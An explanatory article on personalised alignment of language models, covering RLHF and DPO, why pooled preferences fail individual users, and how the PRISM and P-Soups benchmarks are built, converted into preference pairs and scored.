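# Personalised alignment benchmarks: what PRISM and P-Soups measure, and how far results transfer across preference dimensions

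## What does it mean to align a model to one person, and how is it tested?

Personalised alignment adapts a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to one person's preferences. Ordinary alignment trains a model on many people's preferences at once, so the model behaves much the same for every user. A personalised model also receives information about its user, such as which answers that person liked in the past, and should write or rank answers accordingly. Researchers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test cases with a scoring rule. Two that recur in this field are PRISM and P-Soups. PRISM, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains 1,500 people's ratings of live conversations with 21 language models. P-Soups is a set of synthetic preferences that GPT-4 labelled.

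### How preferences train a model

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the one a person prefers. People who would struggle to score an answer out of 100 can usually pick the better of two.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such pairs to train a model's behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to a set of prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 preference pairs per ranking. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt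 and an answer and outputs a number estimating how much people would like the answer. In the last stage, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point, because optimising the score without limit tends to produce answers that score well but read badly.

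The reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the probability of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards. A difference of 0 means even odds, a difference of 1 gives the higher-reward answer about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

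*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO trains the language model on the pairs themselves by minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

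Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the other one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability given by a frozen copy from before training. $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry curve, which turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ sets how tightly the loss ties the model to the frozen copy. The loss falls when training raises the preferred answer's probability, relative to the frozen copy, by more than it raises the other's. Each answer's reward is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the model's probability and the frozen copy's, so the language model also serves as the reward model.

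The formula does not identify the person who made the choice, and the simplest personalised version adds that information. *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the loss unchanged and places a persona beside the prompt. A persona is whatever information a model is given about a person, which can be past choices between answers, past writing, or a description of age, job and interests.

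### Why pooled preferences cannot serve everyone

*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of two people who ask a chatbot for its view on gene editing. User A wants success rates from clinical trials and a discussion of off-target effects. User B wants gene editing compared to an eraser that corrects mistakes in a recipe, without statistics.

Suppose 60 people in 100 side with A, and a reward model trains on all their choices without knowing who made which. The best fit puts the technical answer's reward about 0.4 above the plain one's, since that gap corresponds to a 60% chance of being preferred. The reward model then ranks the technical answer first for all 100 people and is wrong for 40 of them. More data of the same sort would not help, because the model has already learned the 60:40 split correctly. With an even split, the gap would shrink to zero,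 and the reward model would score the two answers equally even though every person clearly prefers one of them. A compromise answer does not solve the problem either. The generic reply that Guan and colleagues set beside the two mentions both potential and open questions, but it lacks A's figures and B's picture.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analysed the general effect of pooling preferences to train a reward model. They call anything that influences a choice but is missing from the model's input "hidden context", including the identity of the person choosing. They proved that under idealised conditions (unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs), a reward model trained on pooled pairs ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each answer by the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives.

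Borda count depends on how often people prefer an answer, not how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. As an illustration, suppose 80% of users are well off, and leaving out the grant benefits each of them by 1 unit but harms each poorer student by 10. Leaving it out then makes students worse off by 1.2 units on average, but the reward model still scores answers without it higher because 80% of the choices favour them.

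It is harder to establish how often people really disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even after being screened and given shared instructions. Some of the remaining 27% must be carelessness or near-ties, and some must be real differences in taste. Ordinary RLHF treats both as noise around an average. Personalised alignment is useful only to the extent that the disagreement is stable, so that a person's past choices help predict the next one.

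### Personalised and pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment, a neighbouring field, is also motivated by the problems of averaging people's preferences. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three aims for the field, which are easiest to tell apart on a question such as "What happens after death?".

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers in a single reply, for example both the biological account and the main religious ones. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide which answers qualify, and deciding badly produces false balance.

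A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whichever perspective it is asked to take, such as a Christian or a secular one. The risk is caricature, because a broad label such as a nationality can hide the differences among the people it covers.

Distributional pluralism means that a model's replies, sampled many times, match the distribution of views in a population. If 55% of the population believes in an afterlife, about 55% of the replies should express that belief. This suits a model that stands in for survey respondents, but it requires choosing a population, and a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious one.

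*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places personalisation under the steerable aim, with a single user's values as the target. This classification is sound but incomplete. In most work on steering, someone names the perspective, such as a culture or a school of ethics, while a personalised model usually has to infer what its user likes from a few choices. Much of what it infers, such as a taste for short answers, has little to do with worldview. Personalisation can also conflict with other aims. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives in its replies, which a user who wants one brief view would consider a fault.

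### Dimensions, directions and scores

Researchers compare people's tastes by breaking them into preference dimensions. Each dimension is a quality that varies between answers and that people may feel differently about, such as how much expertise an answer assumes. A person's preference direction on a dimension is whether they favour more of the quality, less of it, or neither. Li and colleagues use 90 dimensions, drawn from psychological theories of need, earlier alignment research and the interest tags of social platforms. With three directions on each, there are $3^{90}$ possible profiles, or roughly $10^{43}$.

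Guan and colleagues give a finer version, in which a person's stance on each dimension is a number between −1 and 1. The person's overall judgement of an answer is the sum of each stance multiplied by the answer's rating on that dimension. For example, one answer on gene editing might rate 0.9 for technical detail and 0.9 for truthfulness, while a plainer one rates 0.1 and 0.9. User A, with a stance of +1 on both dimensions, values the technical answer at 1.8 and the plain one at 1.0. User B, at −1 on technical detail and +1 on truthfulness, values them at 0 and 0.8. The two users prefer different answers, but both would value either answer less if it were less truthful.

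Truthfulness in this example is a universal value, a quality that nearly everyone wants more of. Technical detail is a matter of personal values, so an answer that pleases one person can displease another. Guan and colleagues give universal values priority, and personal preferences operate within the limits those values set. The distinction is not sharp, since almost everyone wants a helpful answer, but A finds clinical data helpful and B does not. Preferences also change with the situation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, mention someone who wants brevity while driving and expressiveness in casual talk. Most studies nonetheless treat a person's preferences as fixed.

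Li and colleagues give an example in which the two sorts of value conflict. A parent asks an online forum for advice about a ten-year-old who has several learning disabilities and loves theatre. One reply is warm and encouraging, and the other tells the parent to get professional help and stop expecting miracles from strangers. GPT-4o picks the warm reply as the better fit for human preference. The persona in the example is a blunt person who prefers the harsh reply, so a scorer that followed general opinion would get this pair wrong.

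The two most common measures are pairwise accuracy and win rate. Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which a model ranks the preferred answer higher, and guessing gives 50%. A reward model ranks answers by the scores it gives them. For a language model without a reward model, Li and colleagues follow DPO and count a pair as correct if the model favours the preferred answer over the other more strongly than the reference model does. Win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that one model's answers win, as judged by a person or another model. For instance, contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' study preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

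Accuracy measures whether a model can recognise which existing answers a person likes, and win rate measures whether it can write answers the person likes. Win rate depends heavily on the opponent and the judge. In personalised work, the judge is often a language model that is given the persona and chooses between answers on the person's behalf, as GPT-4 does for Li and colleagues. Accuracy depends on which pairs of answers are used. If the answers in a pair differ only in a universal value, a user-blind scorer, which ranks answers without any information about the person, can do as well as a personalised one.

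### Four kinds of transfer

A personalised model is of little use if it works only on its training data. Papers therefore report results on "out-of-distribution" data, which differ in kind from the training data. The term covers at least four different tests.

| What is new at test time | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompts | A model learns from someone's choices on 50 questions and ranks answers to that person's 51st. |
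| People | A model trained on 500 people's choices receives five choices from another person and ranks answers for them. |
| Preference dimensions | The training pairs differ in politeness and length, and the test pairs in how much expertise an answer assumes. |
| Topics or tasks | A model learns someone's taste from news articles and ranks drafts of their emails. |

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) separates new prompts from new people more cleanly than most papers. It divides the data into four parts: a training set, a second set with the same people and new prompts, a third with new people and the same prompts, and a test set in which both are new. The method describes each person's reward as a weighted mix of a few shared reward functions. For a new person, it has to estimate only the weights, from that person's answers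 in the third set.

Tests on new people differ in how much data the model gets about each person. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) splits the 723 PRISM participants it retains into 280 for training, 65 for validation and 378 for testing. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) sets aside half of its users as unseen. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, it gives the model 50 preference pairs from each unseen user before the test, which is more than most people would label before using a chatbot.

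A model may also do well on new people without any personalisation. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four-fifths of their contractors and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 69.6% for the new contractors, against 72.4% for those in the training set. The reward models had no information about any individual, and they worked on new contractors because the contractors had broadly similar preferences.

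Transfer to new topics needs a similar check. *PersRM-R1* (2025) tests reward models on genres of writing absent from its training data. One baseline, an existing reward model, scored 67.8% and 69.2% on the two standard test sets and 64.3% on the new genres. That model had not trained on the familiar genres, so its lower score suggests that the new test is harder. A similar drop in a personalised model would therefore not by itself show a failure to transfer.

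The label "out-of-distribution" rarely makes clear whether the people, the prompts, the task or the preference dimensions are new. Zhang and colleagues claim generalisation to unseen users and, separately, to "an out-of-distribution dataset". Li and colleagues call a benchmark in-distribution if its preference dimensions overlap with those of the training data, and by that definition both PRISM and P-Soups are out-of-distribution. But Li and colleagues' training data come mostly from Reddit threads, while PRISM consists of conversations with chatbots. Testing on PRISM therefore changes the people, the prompts and the task as well as the dimensions, and a single accuracy figure cannot separate their effects.

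## What does PRISM contain, and how is it turned into a test?

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM between 22 November and 22 December 2023. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants filled in a survey about themselves, then talked to language models. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. Most earlier preference datasets recorded little or nothing about the people who made the choices. In PRISM, a participant number links every rating to a detailed profile drawn from that person's survey, which makes the data usable for personalisation.

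### The survey

The survey asked about age, gender, education, religion, ethnicity and similar facts, along with each person's experience of language models. 61% called themselves somewhat familiar with such models and 10% not familiar at all. Participants also wrote a short description of their values and guiding principles, and a second short text in which they imagined telling an AI how to behave in every task, including what they did not want to see. Developers can paste these imagined instructions directly into a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation begins.

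Participants then used a slider to rate how much they agreed with statements, for example that it is important for an AI to be factual and informative. The software recorded each rating as a number from 0 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores.

Nearly everyone wanted factuality, fluency and helpfulness, which had average scores between 86 and 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. People differed much more on whether an AI should reflect their own values. Scores for that item were close to a bell curve, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. This suggests that wanting value alignment is more a matter of personal taste than wanting factuality. The slider measures only how much people care about value alignment, so two people who both put it at 90 might still want opposite answers on abortion.

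### The conversations

In the second stage, Kirk and colleagues asked each person to hold six conversations, two each of three types. In an unguided conversation, people could raise anything they liked. In a values-guided one, they raised something important to them, such as work, religion or family. In a controversy-guided one, they chose a subject on which people in their community or country would disagree. The researchers wanted plenty of disagreement in the data but kept the unguided type as a neutral baseline.

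The participant typed an opening message, and up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, each replied. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, giving two replies to each later message, and the participant rated both. Two replies from the same model tend to be similar, so their scores were closer together than those in the opening turn. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns, and many stopped at the required minimum of two.

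Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly to avoid trying participants' patience and partly because people often prefer longer answers regardless of content. Most models exceeded the limit, and the average reply was 89 words long.

The participants held 8,011 conversations and rated 68,371 replies. At the end of each conversation, they also scored how well their chosen model had performed on qualities such as factuality and fluency, and how much each quality had mattered to their choice. These two sets of scores correlated strongly, except on safety. Both correlated only weakly with the participants' survey answers.

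Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topic, the models or the task design may explain the weak correlation. Scores given after conversations bunched near the top of the scale, and a narrow spread lowers any correlation. Changeable opinions seem a less likely cause. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 530 of the participants their written instructions about 22 months later, and 92% agreed the text still represented their preferences. Whatever the cause, a persona built from someone's survey answers may poorly predict which reply that person will pick.

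### What the ratings revealed

Kirk and colleagues used the data for three case studies. In the first, they examined whether different people start different conversations. Using software that groups texts by meaning, they sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics and left the rest unassigned. People were more likely to bring up abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict when asked to discuss something controversial, and recipes, travel and popular culture when given no guidance.

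Identity also affected which topics people raised, though less. The researchers estimated how much each demographic trait changed the chance that someone would raise each topic, and 11% of these effects were significant at a threshold where chance alone would produce about 1%. For example, women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people talked about elections and travel more than younger people did. Still, most clusters of similar messages came from a mixed group of people. One cluster, around the question "Does God exist?", came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. People who asked the same thing still differed in which replies they preferred.

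The next case study ranked the 21 models by simulating a walk from model to model, in which each step tends towards models that win head-to-head comparisons. A model's score is the share of time the walk spends on it. The rankings depended heavily on who rated the models and what they discussed. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did very well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Mistral-7B rose seven places when the ranking included only participants from Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four places when it included only Americans. GPT models ranked well below their position on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models, often on coding and other practical tasks.

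Kirk and colleagues also looked for features of the replies that could explain the scores. Longer replies, numbered lists and a closing question raised scores. Refusals lowered them, and phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered them by a smaller amount. Together these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The rest could come from the content, the person, or noise in how people use a slider.

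In the last case study, Kirk and colleagues treated the choice of raters as a political question. They drew small panels from the British and American participants, let each panel choose its favourite model, and measured how satisfied the wider group would be with it. Smaller panels more often chose a model that served people worse. Panels of 100 American men made worse choices for the American sample as a whole than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white Americans made slightly better choices for the whole sample than representative ones, but non-white participants were worse off, which an average over everyone would have hidden.

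No model came close to pleasing everyone. If an American participant saw replies from the most popular model and three others chosen at random, they would pick the most popular model's reply 45% of the time, compared with 25% if they chose at random. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy a whole population. This does not mean that each person has a stable favourite, because one person may prefer different models on different topics or rate inconsistently.

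### From ratings to preference pairs

Kirk and colleagues published PRISM as a dataset, with one file of survey answers, one of conversations and one of every rated reply. They did not set a task or a scoring rule, so anyone who wants to test a personalised model on PRISM has to decide which replies to pair, which pairs to discard and which people to hold out.

PRISM's ratings yield more preference pairs than a single choice of the best reply would. If four replies all get different ratings, they can be ranked in full, which gives six pairs. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) compares PRISM with another dataset in which people only mark the best of four replies. That gives three pairs, the best reply against each of the others, because the order of the other three is unknown.

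Suppose a participant asks whether zoos are cruel and rates the four opening replies 82, 74, 70 and 31. A common rule drops any pair whose ratings differ by less than 10% of the scale, because such a small gap may be noise. If that means ten points, the rule gives the following results for the six pairs.

| Pair (ratings) | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 82 and 74 | 8 | dropped |
| 82 and 70 | 12 | kept |
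| 82 and 31 | 51 | kept |
| 74 and 70 | 4 | dropped |
| 74 and 31 | 43 | kept |
| 70 and 31 | 39 | kept |

In the second turn, the participant rates two replies from the winning model at 85 and 80. The rule drops this pair too, so the conversation produces four of a possible seven pairs.

The reply rated 31 loses in three of those four pairs, so if it was a refusal or nonsense, a scorer with no information about the user would get all three right. The rule also removes more pairs from people who use only a small part of the slider. Someone whose scores all fall between 60 and 75 would lose most of their pairs, even if they ranked the replies consistently.

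The dataset can yield at most about 67,000 pairs, with six from each of its 8,011 opening turns and one from each of its 19,161 later turns. Roughly 70% of them would come from opening turns, where the replies come from different models, so differences in the models' abilities can decide many of the pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from PRISM in which a participant asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model, named Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa, and the participant preferred GPT-4's reply, as almost anyone would have.

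*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* describes the most elaborate attempt to remove such pairs. Its benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, takes every pair from every turn, applies the 10% rule and then uses three filters:

- It keeps only people with at least five pairs, which left 52,580 pairs from 1,294 people.
- GPT-4o-mini then judged whether reasonable people could disagree about how to answer each message and about which reply was better. This left 26,663 pairs from 734 people.
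- Five language models acted as judges and saw each pair in both orders. The benchmark's builders removed the pairs on which all five agreed, which left 16,705 pairs from 720 people.

The last two filters removed more than two-thirds of the pairs, and both can remove useful ones. GPT-4o-mini correctly judged what people could disagree about in 83% of hand-labelled examples from Chatbot Arena, so its filter kept some unsuitable pairs and removed some suitable ones. The last filter is meant to remove obvious pairs and pairs where a user picked a nonsensical reply by mistake or out of mischief. But five judges can also unanimously disagree with a user who has unusual taste. If the filter discards such pairs, it loses some of the cases where personalisation would be most useful.

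The filters also change what a score means. They keep only pairs that general-purpose judges found difficult or disagreed about. A model that scores 60% on these pairs would probably predict more than 60% of a person's everyday choices, since many of those are as easy as the one about South Africa's president.

PersonalRewardBench orders each person's conversations by time, uses the first 70% to give the model information about the person, and tests it on the final 30%. Zhang and colleagues use the same pairs for P-GenRM. Other researchers have converted PRISM differently. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports a training set of 57,750 pairs from 1,394 people, more than three times the number of pairs in PersonalRewardBench. Accuracy figures on PRISM are comparable only if they come from the same conversion.

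### Limits of the design

Participants wrote their own messages, so each pair of replies was judged by only one person, apart from rare coincidences like the question about God. Filtering cannot fix this. If one person prefers a brief reply about tax and another prefers a long reply about grief, the two may have different tastes, or both may want brevity on tax and length on grief.

This is a serious problem for methods that learn what people's tastes have in common. PReF, by Shenfeld and colleagues, describes each person's reward as a weighted mix of shared reward functions. It starts from a large grid in which each row is a person, each column is a pair of replies, and each cell records which reply that person prefers. The method depends on finding people who agree on some columns and disagree on others. In PRISM, almost every column has only one filled cell. A model that gave everyone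 identical tastes could fit such a grid perfectly, because no column contains two people who disagree. A reward model that reads the text can compare similar messages, which helps somewhat, but it must then estimate which messages are similar enough.

Because participants choose their own topics, and people with different backgrounds tend to raise different subjects, a message also contains clues about its author. Kirk, Liu and colleagues point out that a model trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings can learn what people who ask a certain kind of question usually like. A user-blind scorer on PRISM therefore has some information about the user, and could appear to adapt to them using only the message.

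Each person also contributes little data. The median person in PersonalRewardBench has 22 pairs from five conversations, and only about 70% of the conversations are available for learning the person's tastes. Several pairs often come from one turn, so they repeat much of the same information. SynthesizeMe found that giving models more of a person's history did not help on PRISM in the way it did on Chatbot Arena. It suggests this may be because extra PRISM data usually means a longer conversation about the same subject, which reveals little about the person's preferences on other subjects.

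The replies are also three years old. They came from 21 models available in 2023, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models that sometimes failed to answer the question. People comparing replies from current models would see fewer factual errors and refusals, so their choices might depend more on taste. The replies would also usually be much longer than 89 words and could differ more in structure and detail. PRISM contains little evidence about preferences between replies like these.

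Finally, although the participants were born in 75 countries, most were born in just a few of them. Kirk and colleagues recruited 300 people each in Britain and the United States to match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, then ran 33 smaller studies in other countries. As a result, 42% were born in one of those two countries. The ten most common countries of birth account for 73% of participants, and the remaining 65 average about six people each. Of the participants grouped under the Middle East, 94% are from Israel. All participants could read English and used a platform for paid online tasks. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample skews white, Western and educated.

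PRISM can have too few participants to form a representative panel, even for its best-covered countries. The sortition study (sortition means choosing a panel by lot to match a population) built a panel of 145 raters to reflect US demographics. Only 56 came from PRISM's American sample, because the researchers drew on other countries to have enough candidates.

### Replacing people's ratings with model-made labels

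Researchers who need many judgements of the same material cannot easily go back to PRISM's 1,500 participants, so two projects kept PRISM's messages and used language models to supply the judgements.

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) designed *PERSONA* as a test that anyone could rerun on a new model. They kept 3,868 of PRISM's opening messages after discarding any that had no question mark, were under five words long or were classified by GPT-4 as uncontroversial. They replaced PRISM's participants with 1,586 fictional Americans, giving each one characteristics from US census records and then adding personality traits, values and habits, some of them written by GPT-4.

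They then matched messages to personas at random, so that a persona's background could not be guessed from the topic. GPT-4 answered each message without seeing the persona, then rewrote its answer to suit the persona. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the preferred one. When GPT-4 played the persona and compared the two answers, it preferred the rewritten one 96% of the time. Each persona has 200 pairs, half for training and half for testing, for a total of 317,200.

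Matching personas to messages at random removes the link between topic and person, and dozens of personas respond to each training message. Personas still share no answer pairs, because each gets its own rewritten answer. The design also creates a new shortcut, because the original answer loses in every pair. A scorer with no information about the user could do well by learning to recognise rewritten text.

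Castricato and colleagues checked the labels with 80 people recruited through Prolific. Each person read one of 20 personas and chose answers on its behalf. Their agreement with GPT-4 mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the recruits were also role-playing, this shows that people and GPT-4 draw similar conclusions from a written description, but not whether a real person who fits the description would make the same choices.

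Shenfeld and colleagues stayed closer to the original participants, keeping the profiles of the 1,500 real people. They selected 2,262 controversial messages, took a reply to each from PRISM, and had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, revise it to suit one randomly chosen participant. For each pair of replies, they then gave GPT-4o the profiles of 50 participants, one at a time, and had it predict which version each would prefer. They presented the two versions in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the first. This produced about 110,000 labels, which fill only about 3% of the full grid of people and pairs, but every pair now has labels for 50 people, which gives PReF the overlap it needs.

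This version of PRISM replaces people's real ratings with GPT-4o's predictions, which are based on their demographics, written values and instructions, and importance scores from the survey. The preferences people stated in the survey correlated only weakly with what they valued in conversation. After ten choices from each new user, PReF's answers won 80.2% of comparisons with unpersonalised ones, but one language model made those choices and another judged the answers, so the score measures how well PReF recovers GPT-4o's interpretation of a profile.

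Shenfeld and colleagues say they had to rely on simulated users for many of their experiments because they lacked overlapping human judgements, and they call for a large dataset of such judgements. Simulation may be good enough to decide which of several models is better on average. When Kirk, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o play returning PRISM participants, it recovered the participants' overall ranking of the models but predicted individual choices far less well than people's own repeated judgements did.

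## What does P-Soups contain, and how is it scored?

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) created P-Soups without human participants. In *Personalized Soups*, they wrote six preferences themselves, had one language model write answers to suit those preferences, and had GPT-4 choose between the answers. They made the data to train and test their method, also called Personalized Soups, which builds a model for each user by merging several others. Other researchers have since used the data as a benchmark for their own methods.

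### Six preferences on three dimensions

The six preferences are short written instructions, two for each of three dimensions.

| Dimension | Preference A | Preference B |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | an elementary school student can easily understand the answer | "only a PhD Student in that specific field could understand" it |
| Informativeness | "concise and to the point" | "very informative", with no background missing |
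| Style | "friendly, witty, funny, and humorous" | "in an unfriendly manner" |

Each simulated user has one of two preferences on each of three dimensions, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible users. For example, one user wants elementary, concise and friendly answers, and another wants expert, informative and unfriendly ones.

Jang and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from GPT4-Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. Tulu-30B, an open model, wrote two answers to each prompt after one preference was added to the prompt as an instruction. GPT-4 then received the same preference and picked the answer that fitted it better. Jang and colleagues' published code runs this process for one preference at a time.

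Given a prompt about inflation and a preference for elementary-level answers, Tulu-30B would write two explanations for a child, and GPT-4 would pick the one a child could follow more easily. Both answers are written to satisfy the user, so the label records which one does so better. In PERSONA, only the winning answer is written to suit the persona.

GPT-4 made each choice based on only one preference, so a model cannot learn from the labels how much a user would give up on one dimension to gain on another. For example, the labels don't show whether a user would prefer a brief but cold answer or a friendly but long one.

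### Four comparisons for each prompt

Jang and colleagues found that reward models trained only on GPT-4's choices between two suitable answers held up less well in the reinforcement learning that followed. They therefore added two more answers to each prompt, a neutral one and a negative one, and called the original two positive. Each prompt then gives four comparisons:

- one positive answer over the other, as GPT-4 decided
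- a positive answer over the neutral one
- a positive answer over the negative one
- the neutral answer over the negative one

The researchers picked the positive answer at random when a comparison needed only one. Only the first comparison requires a judgement from GPT-4, because the labels for the other three follow from the qualities the answers were meant to have. Those three are also easier, since a reward model can learn from them whether an answer has the desired quality at all, while it learns finer differences of degree from the first. Accuracy on P-Soups therefore depends heavily on which of the four comparisons the test includes.

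### Merging one model per preference

Personalized Soups trains a separate copy of Tulu-7B, a smaller model from the same family, for each preference. Each copy, or policy, learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that score well on its own preference. To serve a user with several preferences, the method takes a weighted average of the policies' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts:

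$$\theta_{\text{user}} = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + \dots + w_n\theta_n, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n = 1$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the parameters of the policy trained on preference $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight on that preference. If three policies have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for some parameter and the weights are equal, the merged value is 0.5. Merging requires no training, so a user who switches from friendly to unfriendly answers can have a new model at once.

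Users state their preferences rather than having the method infer them. These preferences determine which policies to merge, and in the published code the merged model also receives them in writing with every prompt.

The main competing method in the paper is Prompted-MORL (multi-objective reinforcement learning), which trains a single policy on all eight preference combinations. Each training prompt includes three written preferences. The reward model scores the answer once for each preference, and the policy learns from the average score.

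Jang and colleagues' case for merging rests largely on how much less training it requires as preferences are added. Six policies cover the eight combinations, and adding two more styles would require eight policies for 16 combinations. With ten dimensions of two preferences each, 20 policies would cover 1,024 combinations. Prompted-MORL trains only one policy, but Jang and colleagues assume that it has to be trained on every combination. This assumption may overstate the advantage of merging, since a model trained on some combinations might also handle the rest.

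Averaging models' parameters does not necessarily average their behaviour, because a network's output is not a simple sum of its parameters. In *Spectral Souping*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) instead combine the scores that several specialised models give to each possible next word. Under certain assumptions, they prove a limit on how far the combination can fall short of a model trained for a single user. Their method beat Personalized Soups on general question answering, prompts for an image generator and simulated sleep coaching, even after they tuned the merging weights for Personalized Soups. They did not use the P-Soups data, so the result concerns the merging method and not the benchmark.

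### The summed win rate

For the test, Jang and colleagues picked 50 open-ended prompts from the Koala evaluation set. They edited out phrases that asked for a certain kind of answer, such as a request for an elementary explanation. Two methods answer each prompt for each of the eight simulated users, which makes 400 comparisons.

The judge compares the two answers on each of the user's three preferences separately. A method gets +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and the sign of the sum decides the comparison. The win rate is the number of comparisons won divided by the number won or lost, so ties don't count.

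For example, a user might want an elementary, concise and friendly answer to the test prompt about whether a banana is a fruit or a herb. The table shows some ways the first method's answer could compare with the second's.

| Elementary | Concise | Friendly | Sum | Result for the first method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | win |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | win |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | win |
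| +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | tie, dropped |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | loss |

The first two rows both count as wins, although the answer in the second was less friendly than the one it was compared with. A method that got the second row's result on every prompt would have a 100% win rate, even though its answers were always less friendly. The rule also weights the three preferences equally, so it cannot represent a user who cares more about friendliness than brevity.

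Dropping ties can remove a large part of the data. When people compared Prompted-MORL with Personalized Soups, Prompted-MORL won 86 comparisons, lost 67 and tied 87. Its win rate of 56% excludes the ties, which were more than a third of the comparisons.

None of the three dimensions covers accuracy, so a wrong answer could still win on all three. For example, Jang and colleagues show a Personalized Soups answer to the banana question for a user who wants elementary, concise and sassy replies, and it contains the false claim that a banana is not a fruit.

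Jang and colleagues saved several versions of each policy during training and kept the one with the highest average reward on the same 50 prompts used for evaluation. This may have slightly inflated the scores of the methods that use reinforcement learning.

### What GPT-4 and human raters preferred

Jang and colleagues compared each of six methods with every other. Two were Prompted-MORL and Personalized Soups. The others were plain Tulu-7B with no information about preferences, Tulu-7B with the preferences written in the prompt, ordinary RLHF trained on GPT-4's judgments of which answer was better in general, and multitask training, in which Tulu-7B learned to imitate the answers GPT-4 had picked for all six preferences.

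GPT-4 judged all 400 comparisons for each pair of methods. The researchers also hired 24 crowdworkers, who judged 240 comparisons per pair using 30 prompts and the same eight users. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Tulu-7B | 44.04% | 42.36% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.57% | 46.71% |
| Preferences in the prompt | 51.68% | 44.74% |
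| Multitask training | 52.99% | 52.20% |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.49% | 58.70% |
| Personalized Soups | 55.23% | 55.29% |

Personalized Soups came first when GPT-4 was the judge, and Prompted-MORL came first when people were. In direct comparisons of the two, Personalized Soups won 174 to 154 according to GPT-4 and lost 67 to 86 according to people. Neither margin is convincing. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons were independent, a gap at least as large as GPT-4's would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time, and one at least as large as the human raters' about one time in seven.

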